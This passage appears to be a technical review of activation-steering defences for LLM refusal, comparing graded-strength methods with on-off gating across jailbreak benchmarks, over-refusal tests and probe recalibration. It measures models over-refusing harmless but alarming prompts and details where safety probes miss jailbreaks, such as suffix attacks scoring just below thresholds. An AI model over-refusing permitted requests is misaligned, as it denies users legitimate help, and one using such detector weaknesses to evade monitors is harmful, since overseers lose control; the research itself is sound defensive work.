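The controller outputs the strength directly, but finding out why it is high means tracing a nonlinear network with 42 million weights. In CLAS, each coefficient is a single dot product, but a 200-token reply from a 32-layer model has 6,400 of them. Gurgurov and colleagues plot the coefficients by layer and token, where the activity concentrates in particular places, and suggest using such maps to audit how a model uses a steering vector. Hsu and colleagues show that their steering vectors also detect the corresponding concept, with an average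 accuracy of 95% in Llama 3.1 8B. That test covers only the vector v, so the weights c that decide the strength would need a separate test.

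## Does graded strength beat on-off gating in tests, above all on borderline prompts?

In most published tests, models steered with AdaSteer or AlphaSteer refuse more harmful prompts than models steered with CAST, the standard on-off gate, and they usually answer more harmless prompts too. On harmless prompts that closely resemble harmful ones, AdaSteer's lead over CAST is small and reverses on some models. Because the methods also differ in vectors, scores, layers and tuning, none of these tests shows how much the grading itself contributes.

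### AdaSteer's own comparison with CAST

*AdaSteer* tested both methods on seven jailbreaks, using harmful requests from AdvBench, and on the 550 harmless but alarming-sounding questions in XSTest and OKTest. GPT-4o judged whether each reply answered the request, and only full answers counted. The comparison also included InferAligner, another on-off method, which steers when a prompt's projection onto safety-related vectors passes a threshold. All figures are percentages.

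| Model and method | Jailbreaks refused | Harmless prompts answered | Win rate on AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 38.1 | 94.4 | 50.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, CAST | 63.4 | 95.0 | 37.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, InferAligner | 71.9 | 80.5 | 47.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSteer | 91.9 | 97.9 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered | 41.4 | 95.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST | 42.0 | 95.6 | 47.9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, InferAligner | 65.9 | 93.4 | 48.8 |
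| Qwen 2.5 7B, AdaSteer | 91.7 | 91.1 | 48.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B, unsteered | 30.3 | 86.3 | 50.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, CAST | 34.1 | 82.0 | 50.3 |
| Gemma 2 9B, InferAligner | 70.7 | 74.5 | 48.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B, AdaSteer | 85.9 | 92.8 | 48.3 |

AdaSteer scores 28 points higher than CAST on jailbreaks in Llama and about 50 points higher in Qwen and Gemma. On over-refusal, Llama and Gemma answer more harmless prompts with AdaSteer than with CAST, but Qwen answers 95.6% with CAST and 91.1% with AdaSteer. CAST hardly changed Qwen's refusals, so its good score there mostly reflects the unsteered model.

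The two on-off methods, InferAligner and CAST, also differ widely. InferAligner beats CAST on jailbreaks by 8, 24 and 37 points in the three models, and AdaSteer, which is graded, beats InferAligner by 20, 26 and 15. The choice of score and vector can therefore matter as much as whether steering is on-off or graded.

CAST seems to have worked badly in this test. In all three models it left refusal of Cipher prompts, which encode the request, at 0%. In Qwen it lowered refusal of AIM prompts from 92% to 80% and of GCG prompts from 88% to 68%, although adding a refusal vector should not lower refusal. Steering may have garbled some replies, which the judge would not have counted as refusals because it only checked whether a reply explicitly rejected the question. In Llama, the low AlpacaEval win rate suggests that the gate also opened on many ordinary prompts.

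(The printed rates for unsteered Llama average 44.6%, not 38.1%. The entry for the Multilingual attack, 67%, is probably a misprint for 22%, which would give the printed average.)

The team's explanation is that CAST separates plain harmful prompts from harmless ones, and that jailbreaks resemble harmless prompts. This weakness is in CAST's score, so it would remain if graded steering replaced the on-off gate. AdaSteer had an advantage here because the team tuned its coefficients on four other jailbreak templates.

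Each row also shows only one setting of its method. On Llama, the team varied the settings of two fixed-strength methods, Jailbreak Antidote and Surgical, and found that with both, refusing more jailbreaks meant answering fewer harmless prompts and giving worse replies. The team didn't vary CAST's settings in the same way, so a different threshold or strength might have given it a better result.

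The Llama figures are also weak evidence for grading because AdaSteer's refusal coefficient on that model is nearly a two-level switch, although its compliance coefficient varies more smoothly.

### PatchBench: an independent test

Canesse and colleagues, who had no method of their own to promote, compared AdaSteer, AlphaSteer, CAST and always-on steering in PatchBench. They collected 27,870 prompts from 37 public jailbreak datasets and kept 15,314 after removing duplicates, malformed items and weakly harmful requests. They ran these through eight open models, and the classifier WildGuard identified 6,380 replies that gave harmful help. A language model then ranked each model's replies by harmfulness, and the team read the top 200 and kept 50 per model.

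The model Mistral Large generated 29 neighbours for each of the 50 prompts. Nineteen are harmful variants: ten paraphrases, translations into French and Spanish, and versions with altered punctuation, capitals or spelling. The other ten are harmless. Five keep the structure of the original request, including any multiple-choice options, but replace the harmful goal. The other five reuse the original request's alarming words in a harmless or informational question.

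The harmful score is the share of 20 prompts, the original and its 19 harmful variants, that the model refuses. The harmless score is the share of the ten harmless neighbours that the model doesn't refuse. The test gives each model 1,000 harmful prompts and 500 harmless ones. The table gives the harmful score, then the harmless score.

| Model | Unsteered | Always on | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
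|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 40.1 / 98.6 | 95.6 / 66.8 | 82.5 / 82.4 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 32.2 / 99.2 | 89.9 / 63.2 | 67.5 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 73.2 / 95.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.2 / 97.1 | 88.4 / 47.8 | 81.5 / 70.8 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.7 / 73.8 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 18.2 / 98.8 | 87.1 / 28.4 | 58.5 / 76.8 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 65.8 / 94.8 |
| Average of the four | 30.4 / 98.4 | 90.2 / 51.5 | 72.5 / 80.3 | 85.3 / 83.1 | 79.8 / 89.7 |
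| Llama 4 Scout | 18.0 / 98.6 | 62.5 / 94.5 | 44.6 / 94.6 | 73.6 / 84.2 | 79.7 / 74.8 |

On average, AdaSteer beats CAST by 12.8 points on harmful prompts and by 2.8 on harmless ones. Its lead on harmful prompts is much smaller than in AdaSteer's own tests. AlphaSteer is more consistent, beating CAST on both scores in all four smaller models.

Using the penalties and the 10% share of harmful prompts from the earlier loss calculation, the average loss is 0.28 for AdaSteer, 0.27 for AlphaSteer and 0.42 for CAST. The earlier figures were 0.52 for always-on steering and 0.64 for no steering.

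AdaSteer's lead over CAST on harmless prompts reverses in two models. In Llama 3.1 8B, AdaSteer's refusal rate on harmful prompts is 7.0 points higher than CAST's, but its answer rate on harmless prompts is 5.5 points lower. In Llama 4 Scout, which has 109 billion parameters, its refusal rate is 29.0 points higher and its answer rate 10.4 points lower. AlphaSteer also answers far fewer harmless prompts than CAST in Scout.

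AdaSteer is still worth using in these two models if harmful prompts are common enough. With errors weighted as before, it has the lower expected loss in Llama 3.1 8B when more than about 8% of prompts are harmful, and in Scout when more than about 4% are.

Scout's results also show a problem with comparing methods at a single setting. Always-on steering answered 94.5% of the harmless neighbours on Scout, so there was plenty of room to increase the strength. CAST answered almost the same share, 94.6%, but its refusal rate on harmful prompts was 17.9 points lower. A higher strength would probably have made both methods refuse more harmful prompts.

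### Are the harmless neighbours borderline?

A borderline prompt is one whose score falls near the threshold. Canesse and colleagues do not report scores for individual prompts, so we know only that the neighbours are borderline in their wording, and they may not fall near a particular gate's threshold. They are still the closest available test, and a much harder one than the Alpaca instructions on which CAST originally did well.

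The harmful prompts probably include many that lie near the model's own refusal boundary. Every source prompt got a harmful answer in the original run, yet the unsteered models refused between 18% and 40% of the harmful set. Small changes in wording, language or spelling turned many answers into refusals.

Harmless prompts can resemble harmful ones in their wording or their structure. In Llama 3.1 8B, AlphaSteer caused few extra refusals on harmless requests with alarming words but many on those that kept a harmful prompt's structure. CAST also did worse on structure in this model, while AdaSteer caused substantial extra refusals on alarming words. In Gemma, CAST did worse on alarming words, and AdaSteer's extra refusals there were milder. On harmless requests with alarming words, the typical borderline case, neither graded strength nor on-off gating does better in every model.

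The Llama reversal depends on who writes the neighbours. Canesse and colleagues generated a second set with GPT-4o and repeated the evaluation:

| Model | CAST, Mistral Large set | CAST, GPT-4o set | AdaSteer, Mistral Large set | AdaSteer, GPT-4o set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 82.5 / 82.4 | 81.6 / 77.2 | 87.9 / 84.4 | 89.4 / 85.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 67.5 / 91.4 | 59.6 / 91.4 | 77.2 / 96.0 | 75.8 / 94.2 |
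| Llama 3.1 8B | 81.5 / 70.8 | 81.6 / 60.6 | 88.5 / 65.3 | 87.6 / 70.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58.5 / 76.8 | 60.9 / 66.4 | 87.6 / 86.7 | 82.9 / 90.4 |
| Average | 72.5 / 80.3 | 70.9 / 73.9 | 85.3 / 83.1 | 83.9 / 85.1 |

With the GPT-4o neighbours, AdaSteer beats CAST on both scores in all four models. Its average lead on harmless prompts grows from 2.8 to 11.2 points. This is a large change for the comparison between a graded method and a gate, although Canesse and colleagues call the differences between the two sets marginal and the ranking of the methods by average score is the same.

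Most of it comes from CAST, whose harmless score fell by about 10 points in both Llama and Gemma. The score for always-on steering, which uses the same refusal vector, didn't fall in either model, so the gate must have opened on more of the new harmless prompts. That could happen if many neighbours lie close to the threshold, where a small change in wording switches steering from off to on. The gate may also have overfitted to one writer's style, because the team chose the gate's threshold using validation prompts from the same neighbour families.

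Sampling error adds to the uncertainty, and the 5.5-point reversal in Llama could be mostly noise. With 500 harmless prompts, a score near 70% has a standard error of about 2 points if the prompts are independent. The true error is probably larger because the prompts come in groups of ten built from the same source prompt.

### The cost on exam questions

CAST has a clear advantage on ordinary ability. These are the changes in MMLU accuracy, in percentage points:

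| Model | Always on | CAST | AdaSteer | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | −20.8 | −3.4 | −2.5 | −4.9 |
| Mistral 7B | −21.6 | −1.2 | −11.9 | −10.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −6.2 | −0.1 | −5.8 | −2.5 |
| Gemma 3 4B | −17.2 | −0.5 | −4.0 | −10.2 |
| Average | −16.5 | −1.3 | −6.0 | −7.0 |

AdaSteer loses more than CAST in three of the four models, and in Llama it loses nearly as much as always-on steering. This is probably because AdaSteer computes two coefficients for every prompt and nothing in its formulas makes their effects cancel on an exam question, whereas a closed gate adds no steering at all.

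A graded mapping can also leave harmless prompts alone if it stays at zero below some score. AlphaSteer should do the same, but it protects only prompts that resemble its harmless training data, which here came from Alpaca and CoCoNot. A prompt with five worked examples followed by a multiple-choice question may differ too much from that data to be protected.

This is PatchBench's strongest result in favour of on-off gating. Most traffic to a chat model is ordinary, so a method that does better on borderline prompts could still do more damage overall. MMLU overstates or understates that damage by an unknown amount, because it tests one-letter answers rather than long replies.

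### What moving a gate's threshold does

A threshold sweep changes which prompts get steered while keeping the vector and strength fixed. A threshold loose enough to pass every prompt is the same as always-on steering, and one strict enough to pass none leaves the model unsteered. Any threshold in between produces some share of the refusals that always-on steering adds on harmful prompts and some share of those it adds on harmless ones.

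PatchBench gives three points on this curve for each model, because CAST used the same refusal vector and strength as the always-on method. The table below, calculated from the published scores, shows how much of the always-on effect remains with gating.

| Model | Share of extra harmful refusals kept | Share of extra harmless refusals remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 76% | 51% |
| Mistral 7B | 61% | 22% |
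| Llama 3.1 8B | 88% | 53% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 58% | 31% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 60% | 98% |

A gate that opened at random would have the same share in both columns. CAST does much better than that in the four smaller models. It does worse in Scout, but the second figure there is imprecise because always-on steering caused only about 20 extra refusals per 500 harmless prompts.

A fair sweep would have to vary CAST's steering strength as well as its threshold, because changing the threshold alone won't always let CAST match AdaSteer. In Llama 3.1 8B, always-on steering reaches a harmful score of 88.4, about the same as AdaSteer's 88.5, so CAST's gate would have to open on nearly every harmful prompt to do as well. In Gemma, AdaSteer scores 87.6, above the 87.1 for always-on steering.

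Sadeghi and Becker's work on abstention sets a useful standard for gates. They asked three models 4,000 factual questions from PopQA and allowed "I don't know" as an answer. For each question, they collected the model's most probable answer and five random samples. They called an error uncertain if none of the six answers was correct and the most probable answer appeared in at most two of the five samples. They called an error confident if the most probable answer appeared in at least four.

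Steering towards "unknown" raised abstention by 18 to 44 points on uncertain errors, but only by 2 to 5 points on confident ones. It also made the models abstain on some questions they had answered correctly. Sadeghi and Becker then steered only the questions that a probe flagged as unlikely to have a correct answer within the model's reach. Before the experiment, they required the gate to keep at least 80% of the added abstention on uncertain errors and at most half of the unwanted abstention on correct answers. The gate protected correct answers, but it met both requirements only in Qwen 3.5 9B.

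Under the same limits, applied to the PatchBench figures with refusal in place of abstention, CAST fails in all five models, though it comes close in Qwen (76% and 51%) and Llama 3.1 8B (88% and 53%). AdaSteer would pass in Qwen and Gemma, and AlphaSteer in Qwen and Llama 3.1 8B. The comparison is looser for AdaSteer and AlphaSteer because they don't use the always-on vector.

A gate's results also depend heavily on the data used to fit it. Kwon and colleagues fitted a CAST gate to Llama 3.1 8B that read layer 13 with a threshold of 0.25, and it flagged many harmless maths problems. When Canesse and colleagues fitted CAST to the same model, the model's score fell by only 0.07 points on MMLU, which includes maths among many other subjects.

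### Toxicity under an equal budget

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (DSAS) compared methods more fairly in one respect. It varied each method's overall strength and reported the lowest toxicity each reached within the same limits on side effects. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text, could rise by at most 5% on Wikipedia sentences, and MMLU accuracy could fall by at most 3%. The table shows the percentage of toxicity in replies to prompts designed to provoke it.

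| Method | Strength | Qwen 2.5 1.5B | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | none | 25.5 | 18.5 | 29.4 |
| Vector addition | constant | 13.7 | 4.5 | 14.2 |
| CAST | on-off | 11.5 | 14.1 | 11.1 |
| Vector addition with DSAS | graded | 8.6 | 3.5 | 9.8 |
| MERA | graded | 13.2 | 4.6 | 15.3 |
| AlphaSteer | graded | 11.4 | 6.9 | 16.3 |

DSAS combined with vector addition beats CAST in all three models, but graded methods don't beat it consistently. MERA loses to CAST in both Qwen models. AlphaSteer roughly ties with CAST in the smaller Qwen model and loses by 5 points in the larger one. In Qwen 2.5 7B, CAST also beats DSAS when DSAS controls two other steering methods (13.8% and 12.8%).

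CAST did poorly in Gemma because its gate stayed shut so often that raising the steering strength hardly reduced toxicity. Even constant steering did far better. The threshold fitting may be part of the cause. The search covered 0 to 0.05 for all three models, and the best value for the smaller Qwen model was 0.049, almost at the upper end. A wider search, like the one from 0 to 1 in PatchBench, might have found a better gate for the Qwen model.

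The DSAS results are more convincing in the comparison with constant strength, which keeps the steering method the same. Adding the graded probability lowered toxicity for all three steering methods in all three models, for example from 13.7% to 8.6% for vector addition in the smaller Qwen model. An on-off gate using the same probe might have achieved much of this gain, but the team didn't test one.

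They compared two graded shapes, a sigmoid and a ReLU, in a version of DSAS that learns the strength together with the steering. The ReLU is zero below a certain point and then rises in a straight line without an upper limit. Toxicity was 6.1%, 0.9% and 14.8% with the sigmoid and 5.2%, 1.6% and 12.9% with the ReLU. Neither shape had the lowest toxicity in all three cases, and the learned steering also differs between the two versions.

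Toxicity is an imperfect stand-in for refusal. The limits on side effects were based on encyclopaedia text and exam questions, so the test included no harmless requests with alarming wording. DSAS sets a new strength at every token, whereas CAST makes one decision for the whole reply. The difference between their results could come from how often they set the strength as much as from the shape of the mapping from score to strength.

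### Why the comparisons don't isolate the mapping

Canesse and colleagues used the same test prompts, classifier and validation data for every method, which removes several sources of unfairness. CAST and AdaSteer still differ in many ways in their experiment:

| | CAST | AdaSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal vector | contrast between refusing and complying reply openings | contrast between harmful prompts refused and answered |
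| Score | similarity to one condition vector | positions along two directions |
| Possible push | towards refusal, or none | towards or away from refusal |
| Layers steered | middle half of the model | from the middle layers, with compliance steering in the last quarter |
| Strength | one value from the always-on method | two fitted lines with upper and lower bounds |
| Harmless training data | Alpaca | Alpaca and CoCoNot |

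The strength setting probably hurt CAST's results. The team chose it for a method that steers every prompt, where strong steering does a lot of damage to responses to ordinary prompts. A gate leaves most ordinary prompts unsteered, so it can usually use a higher strength. AdaSteer's ability to steer away from refusal may matter even more, because removing its compliance vector sharply increased over-refusal in Llama and Qwen.

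Some comparisons do keep the vector fixed. PatchBench compares always-on steering with CAST, which shows the effect of adding a gate. Comparing constant steering with DSAS shows the effect of adding graded strength. Hsu and colleagues compared learned coefficients with a constant strength on the same vectors, but the constant strength already made models refuse 95% of toxic prompts. None of these papers compares an on-off gate with graded strength while keeping the vector, layers and score the same. AdaSteer's ablations remove or replace a vector but keep the clipped lines.

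### A matched test of step against ramp

A test of the mapping alone would use one refusal vector, one set of steered layers and one harm score x, read from the prompt before steering begins. The step and the ramp would be

step: λ = Λ if x ≥ θ, otherwise 0

ramp: λ = Λ · min(1, max(0, (x − θ)/w + ½))

Here Λ is the maximum strength, θ is the threshold and w is the width of the ramp. The ramp reaches half strength at θ and becomes the step as w shrinks to zero. With the same θ and Λ, the ramp and the step differ only on prompts whose scores lie within w/2 of θ. Those are the borderline prompts, so their results should appear separately.

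In this invented example, Λ = 1, θ = 0.5 and w = 0.6, so the ramp runs from 0.2 to 0.8. The response to each prompt changes abruptly from answer to refusal at that prompt's flip point.

| Prompt | Score | Flip point | Step | Ramp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, in mild words | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0, answered | 0.33, refused |
| Harmful, in technical words | 0.60 | 0.40 | 1, refused | 0.67, refused |
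| Harmful, in a jailbreak | 0.55 | 0.80 | 1, refused | 0.58, answered |
| Harmless, in a harmful prompt's format | 0.55 | 0.70 | 1, refused | 0.58, answered |
| Harmless, in alarming words | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0, answered | 0.42, refused |
| Harmless, slightly unusual | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0, answered | 0.17, answered |

With either mapping, the model refuses two of the three harmful prompts and one of the three harmless ones, but it handles different prompts correctly. With the ramp, it refuses the mildly worded request, which is easy to flip, but not the jailbreak, which is hard to flip. If the jailbreak had a flip point of 0.5, the model would refuse all three harmful prompts with the ramp, at the same over-refusal rate. If the mildly worded request had a flip point of 0.9, the step would do better. The test set therefore needs both mildly worded requests and jailbreaks, because including only one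 kind could determine which mapping does better.

Each reply depends only on the prompt and the strength, because the strength stays fixed for the whole reply and the model always picks its most probable next token. A researcher could therefore generate a reply to every prompt once at each of 11 strengths, from zero to the largest under consideration, and label each reply as a refusal or an answer. The researcher could then score any mapping from probe score to strength using the stored replies, without generating new ones, by rounding each strength to the nearest of the 11. For 1,500 prompts, about the size of PatchBench for one model, this takes 16,500 replies. The labels also give each prompt's flip point.

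To compare the mappings at equal over-refusal, a researcher would first set a limit, such as refusing at most 10% of the borderline harmless prompts. On validation prompts, they would search over θ and Λ for the step, and over θ, Λ and w for the ramp. For each mapping, they would keep the setting that refuses the largest share of harmful prompts within the limit, then compare the two settings on test prompts built from different source requests. Repeating this at limits of 2%, 5% and 20% would show whether the result depends on the limit.

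The ramp includes the step as a special case and has an extra parameter. With a fine enough parameter grid, it can't do worse on the validation prompts, so only the test prompts give a fair comparison. An over-refusal rate of 10% on validation may also become 8% or 13% on the test set, so the researcher should plot harmful refusals against harmless refusals for both mappings and compare the curves at the same over-refusal rate.

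If the ramp wins, two controls would help explain why. The first shuffles the ramp's strengths among the prompts that receive some steering. If the results stay the same, the score carries no useful information about how much steering each prompt needs. The second takes every prompt that the step steers into refusal and steers it at its own flip point instead. This leaves the refusals unchanged and shows how much damage to the text a perfect graded strength could avoid.

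The sample has to be large because the two mappings will agree on most prompts. If the ramp alone refuses 5% of the harmful prompts and the step alone refuses 2%, the difference is 3 points. With 1,000 independent prompts, the standard error of that difference is about 0.8 points. PatchBench has only 50 source prompts per model, each with 19 variants. If all the variants of a source behaved alike, the standard error would be 3.7 points, larger than the difference.

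In that worst case, a researcher would need about 300 source prompts per model for a 3-point difference to be twice its standard error. Canesse and colleagues found an average of about 800 candidate failures per model before narrowing the list to 50, so enough harmful prompts probably exist for most models.

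## What happens to the strength when the score is wrong?

When a probe score is wrong, the steering strength set from it is wrong too. The shape of the mapping from score to strength determines which prompts get the wrong strength and by how much, but it affects how many replies change less than one might expect. Scores are often wrong because new prompts differ from those used to fit the probe and its threshold. Rescaling the scores corrects some of these errors. Another remedy is to steer less on prompts unlike the fitting data, but this is a risky default if the unfamiliar prompt is a jailbreak.

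### One shift, three mappings

This example compares the step and two versions of the ramp from the previous section, with a maximum strength of 1 and a threshold of 0.5. The gentle ramp has a width of 1, so its strength equals the score. The steep ramp has a width of 0.1, so its strength rises from 0 at a score of 0.45 to 1 at 0.55. Five invented harmful prompts have a flip point of 0.4, and a jailbreak lowers each prompt's score by 0.06. The table shows the strength before and after the jailbreak.

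| Score | Step | Gentle ramp | Steep ramp |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 → 0.14 | 0 → 0 | 0.20 → 0.14 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.43 → 0.37 | 0 → 0 | 0.43 → 0.37 | 0 → 0 |
| 0.53 → 0.47 | 1 → 0 | 0.53 → 0.47 | 0.8 → 0.2 |
| 0.58 → 0.52 | 1 → 1 | 0.58 → 0.52 | 1 → 0.7 |
| 0.90 → 0.84 | 1 → 1 | 0.90 → 0.84 | 1 → 1 |

The step changes one strength by the full amount, the gentle ramp changes all five slightly, and the steep ramp changes two by a lot. But with each mapping, the model stops refusing exactly one prompt. That prompt is the one at 0.53 for the step and the steep ramp, and the one at 0.43 for the gentle ramp.

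A refusal turns into an answer if the score was less than 0.06 above the threshold, which is the score at which the mapping reaches the flip point. The threshold is 0.5 for the step, 0.4 for the gentle ramp and 0.49 for the steep one. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, 6% of prompts fall in this band under each mapping, so all three lose the same number of refusals. A gentle slope therefore keeps each error in strength small, but it doesn't make the decisions more robust when replies flip abruptly.

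Real scores are spread unevenly, which can give the gentle slope an advantage. *Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani et al., 2026) tested MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of stored harmful and harmless prompts. In Llama 2 7B, a threshold that flagged 5.4% of harmless prompts from real users caught only 11.4% of the attacks in one family, which combine a template with an adversarial suffix. A slightly looser threshold, which flagged 7.6% of the harmless prompts, caught all of them, so most of the family scored just below the first threshold. A switch at the first threshold would leave those attacks unsteered, while a gentle ramp would steer them at almost half the maximum strength. That would make the model refuse them if their flip points are low, but harmless prompts with the same scores would be steered just as strongly.

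AdaSteer's narrow ramp in Llama behaves like a steep one, though its bounds limit how much a large error in the score can change the strength. AlphaSteer has no upper bound, so its error in strength keeps growing with the error in the score.

### Why scores shift

Developers often fit thresholds on curated instructions, but real users' prompts tend to score differently. Tehabsim and colleagues trained a linear probe on 800 harmful and 800 harmless prompts, then set its threshold to flag 5% of the prompts in Dolly, a public set of written instructions. They tested it on harmless prompts from ToxicChat and on twelve families of jailbreaks. Then they reset the threshold to flag 5% of separate real-user prompts and repeated the test.

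| Model | Harmless user prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, Dolly threshold | Jailbreaks caught, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 19.8 | 95.4 | 70.5 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12.4 | 88.0 | 68.3 |
| Mistral 7B | 16.6 | 76.5 | 50.6 |
| Vicuna 7B | 16.4 | 76.5 | 40.3 |

A gate with the Dolly threshold would steer two to four times as many harmless user prompts as the developer intended. Correcting the threshold lowers detection by 20 to 36 percentage points. With a stricter false-alarm limit of 1%, the probe detected only 19% to 42% of jailbreaks on average.

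The share of prompts that a threshold flags also changes between two collections of real conversations, though less. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026), thresholds that flagged 1% of the prompts in one collection flagged 2.0% to 3.6% in another. At every threshold tested, the monitors also flagged requests the model answered less often than requests it refused. The scores therefore tend to be too low on the harmful prompts that most need steering, the ones the model would otherwise answer.

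Scores for harmless prompts on a dangerous topic can shift even further than scores for ordinary traffic. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built pairs of requests that share a topic and a similar form but ask for different things, such as deploying a malicious program or analysing it after an attack. He used the difference between the average activations on AdvBench and Alpaca prompts as a harm direction, and set the threshold to catch about 95% of harmful requests. On 70 new pairs, the five models' detectors caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also flagged 69% to 99% of their harmless partners. The same thresholds flagged at most 1.2% of the harmless prompts in XSTest. A gate can therefore look safe on XSTest and still steer nearly every legitimate question about a dangerous subject.

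### Why raw scores have no common scale

Different kinds of probe produce different scores for the same prompt. In the toy model, the activation (3, 2) has a projection of 2.8, but its raw dot product with the difference vector is 17. A logistic probe with its boundary at a projection of 2.5 might give it log-odds of 0.3, which is a probability of 57%. A threshold of 2.5 is right for the projection, but if the score were a probability, every prompt would fall below it.

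Bajwa and Poesio avoided thresholds in their October 2026 study of probes for deception, high-stakes situations and sycophancy. They note that logistic regression centres its scores at zero while the raw difference-in-means projection does not, and that thresholds aren't comparable between familiar and new data either. They instead measured AUROC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. For the high-stakes probes, AUROC was 0.89 to 1.00 on held-out familiar data and fell by 0.20 to 0.28 on real conversations, so the order of the scores was also less reliable on new data.

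Bajwa and Poesio defined a common unit for steering vectors by scaling each vector so that a coefficient of 1 moves the average example without the behaviour onto the average example with it. A developer can similarly standardise probe scores by replacing each one with its percentile among a fixed set of reference prompts. A slope fitted on percentiles has the same meaning for any probe, although the percentiles still shift if the traffic no longer resembles the reference set.

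### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration leaves the probe alone and adjusts its output, using new prompts with known labels. The two standard methods start from the probe's log-odds z. *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration* (2026) writes them as

temperature scaling: p = sigmoid(z / β)

Platt scaling: p = sigmoid(a·z + b)

and fits the constants by making the held-out labels as probable as possible. Temperature scaling makes the probabilities more or less extreme but can't move the boundary, because log-odds of zero still give 50%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) makes the same distinction and notes that the offset b can correct a probe that predicts one class too often. If new prompts with an even chance of being harmful get z = −1.5, the probe reports 18%. Temperature scaling with β = 2 raises this to 32%, while Platt scaling with b = 1.5 gives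 the correct 50%.

Platt scaling, which replaces the score z with a·z + b, has the same effect as refitting the ramp. A ramp with threshold θ and width w becomes one with threshold (θ − b)/a and width w/a. For example, with a = 0.5 and b = 1, a ramp from −2 to 2 in log-odds becomes a ramp from −6 to 2. A developer with labelled new prompts could therefore skip fitting probabilities and search for θ and w directly, scoring each pair by the replies it produces.

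The evidence on recalibrating activation probes comes mostly from other tasks. In *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts*, Mishra, Abu-Hanna and Calixto (2026) trained probes to detect whether a medical statement was correct and tested them on four writing styles in four models. Platt scaling cut the expected calibration error from 0.341 to 0.135, but calibration was still poor in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and style. Mishra and colleagues usually treat an error below 0.05 as good. The calibration sets held only about 100 statements, which may explain part of the remaining error. The best cutoff also varied with the writing style, so one correction wouldn't suit all users. DSAS's low calibration error was measured on a half-toxic set, so it doesn't show how well DSAS is calibrated on other kinds of text.

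Rescaling the score can't help when the probe ranks prompts wrongly, because it keeps them in the same order. When Schwarz refitted the threshold on some of his matched pairs and tested it on the others, the average of the two error rates was still 23% to 33%. New classifiers trained on matched pairs reduced it to 4% to 11% in the three models tested, so the activations contained a distinction that the original direction had missed. Logistic and nonlinear probes trained on the original broad data made the opposite mistake, flagging at most 21% of the harmless partners but catching only 20% to 67% of the harmful requests.

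Adding examples of a new attack to a detector's data can also make it worse at detecting other attacks. Tehabsim and colleagues replaced 200 of MTK's 800 stored harmful prompts with prompts shaped like the suffix attack. In Llama 3, detection of that attack rose from 0.2% to 100%, but average detection of the other eleven attack families fell from 78.5% to 72.7%. In Mistral, detection of the other families fell from 47.2% to 9.5%, and detection of the suffix attack also fell.

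*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) distinguishes three requirements: enough data to certify a threshold, scores that separate the classes, and new inputs that match the calibration set. More calibration data of the same kind helps only with the first. With m independent harmless prompts, a new one has at most a 1/(m + 1) chance of scoring above them all, so certifying a 1% false-alarm rate takes at least 99 prompts. Another approach gives more weight to old examples that resemble the new traffic. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026), which is about language models used as judges, explains that this requires the new inputs to lie within the range of the old ones, so it may not work for a truly new jailbreak.

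### A separate check for unfamiliar inputs

Dalili, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Optimal Bridge for Riemannian Activation Steering*, separate how strongly to steer from whether the data justify steering at all. Their method, COBRAS, steers models towards truthful, helpful or non-toxic replies. It rotates the activation at one layer towards stored examples of the wanted behaviour and away from examples of the unwanted one. The size of the rotation is

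rotation = T · s · g · (angle between the activation and μ)

T is an overall scale and μ is the unit vector from the unwanted average to the wanted one. The alignment coefficient s sets the strength, and the support gate g reduces it on unfamiliar prompts.

The alignment coefficient is

s = 1 / (1 + e^(2κ·cos(h, μ)))

where h is the activation and κ is usually 20. At a cosine of −0.1 it is 0.98, at 0 it is 0.5 and at 0.1 it is 0.02, so it is a fairly steep mapping. An error of 0.05 in the cosine can lower s from 0.5 to 0.12. An unfamiliar activation might also happen to point away from μ and get nearly full strength.

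The support gate is meant to catch such cases. It measures how close the last prompt token's activation lies to both sets of stored examples, then ranks the prompt against a reference set of familiar ones. If r is the share of reference prompts that are closer to the examples, the gate is

g = min(1, (1 − r)/(1 − p))

With p = 0.7, a prompt at the 70th percentile or below gets the full strength, one at the 85th gets half, and one further out than every reference prompt gets none. Familiar prompts also lose some steering, because the formula gives them an average gate of 0.85, close to the 85.1% that Dalili and colleagues measured.

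A simpler gate can be added to any steering method. It uses the distance d from the prompt to its 32nd nearest unwanted example:

g = 1 / (1 + (d/d_ref)^200)

The reference distance d_ref is the 98th percentile of the same distance among the stored examples. Dalili and colleagues fitted four methods on TruthfulQA for Llama 3.1 8B and tested them with and without this nearest-neighbour gate. The three numbers in each cell are the percentage of TruthfulQA answers that were both truthful and informative, accuracy on GSM8K (school maths problems), and accuracy on MMLU. Without steering, they were 43.0 / 48.7 / 61.6.

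| Method | No gate | Nearest-neighbour gate |
|---|---|---|
| CAA (a fixed vector) | 61.0 / 15.8 / 59.8 | 58.6 / 48.9 / 61.6 |
| ODESteer (a direction that follows the activation) | 62.5 / 20.4 / 60.4 | 58.2 / 49.5 / 61.6 |
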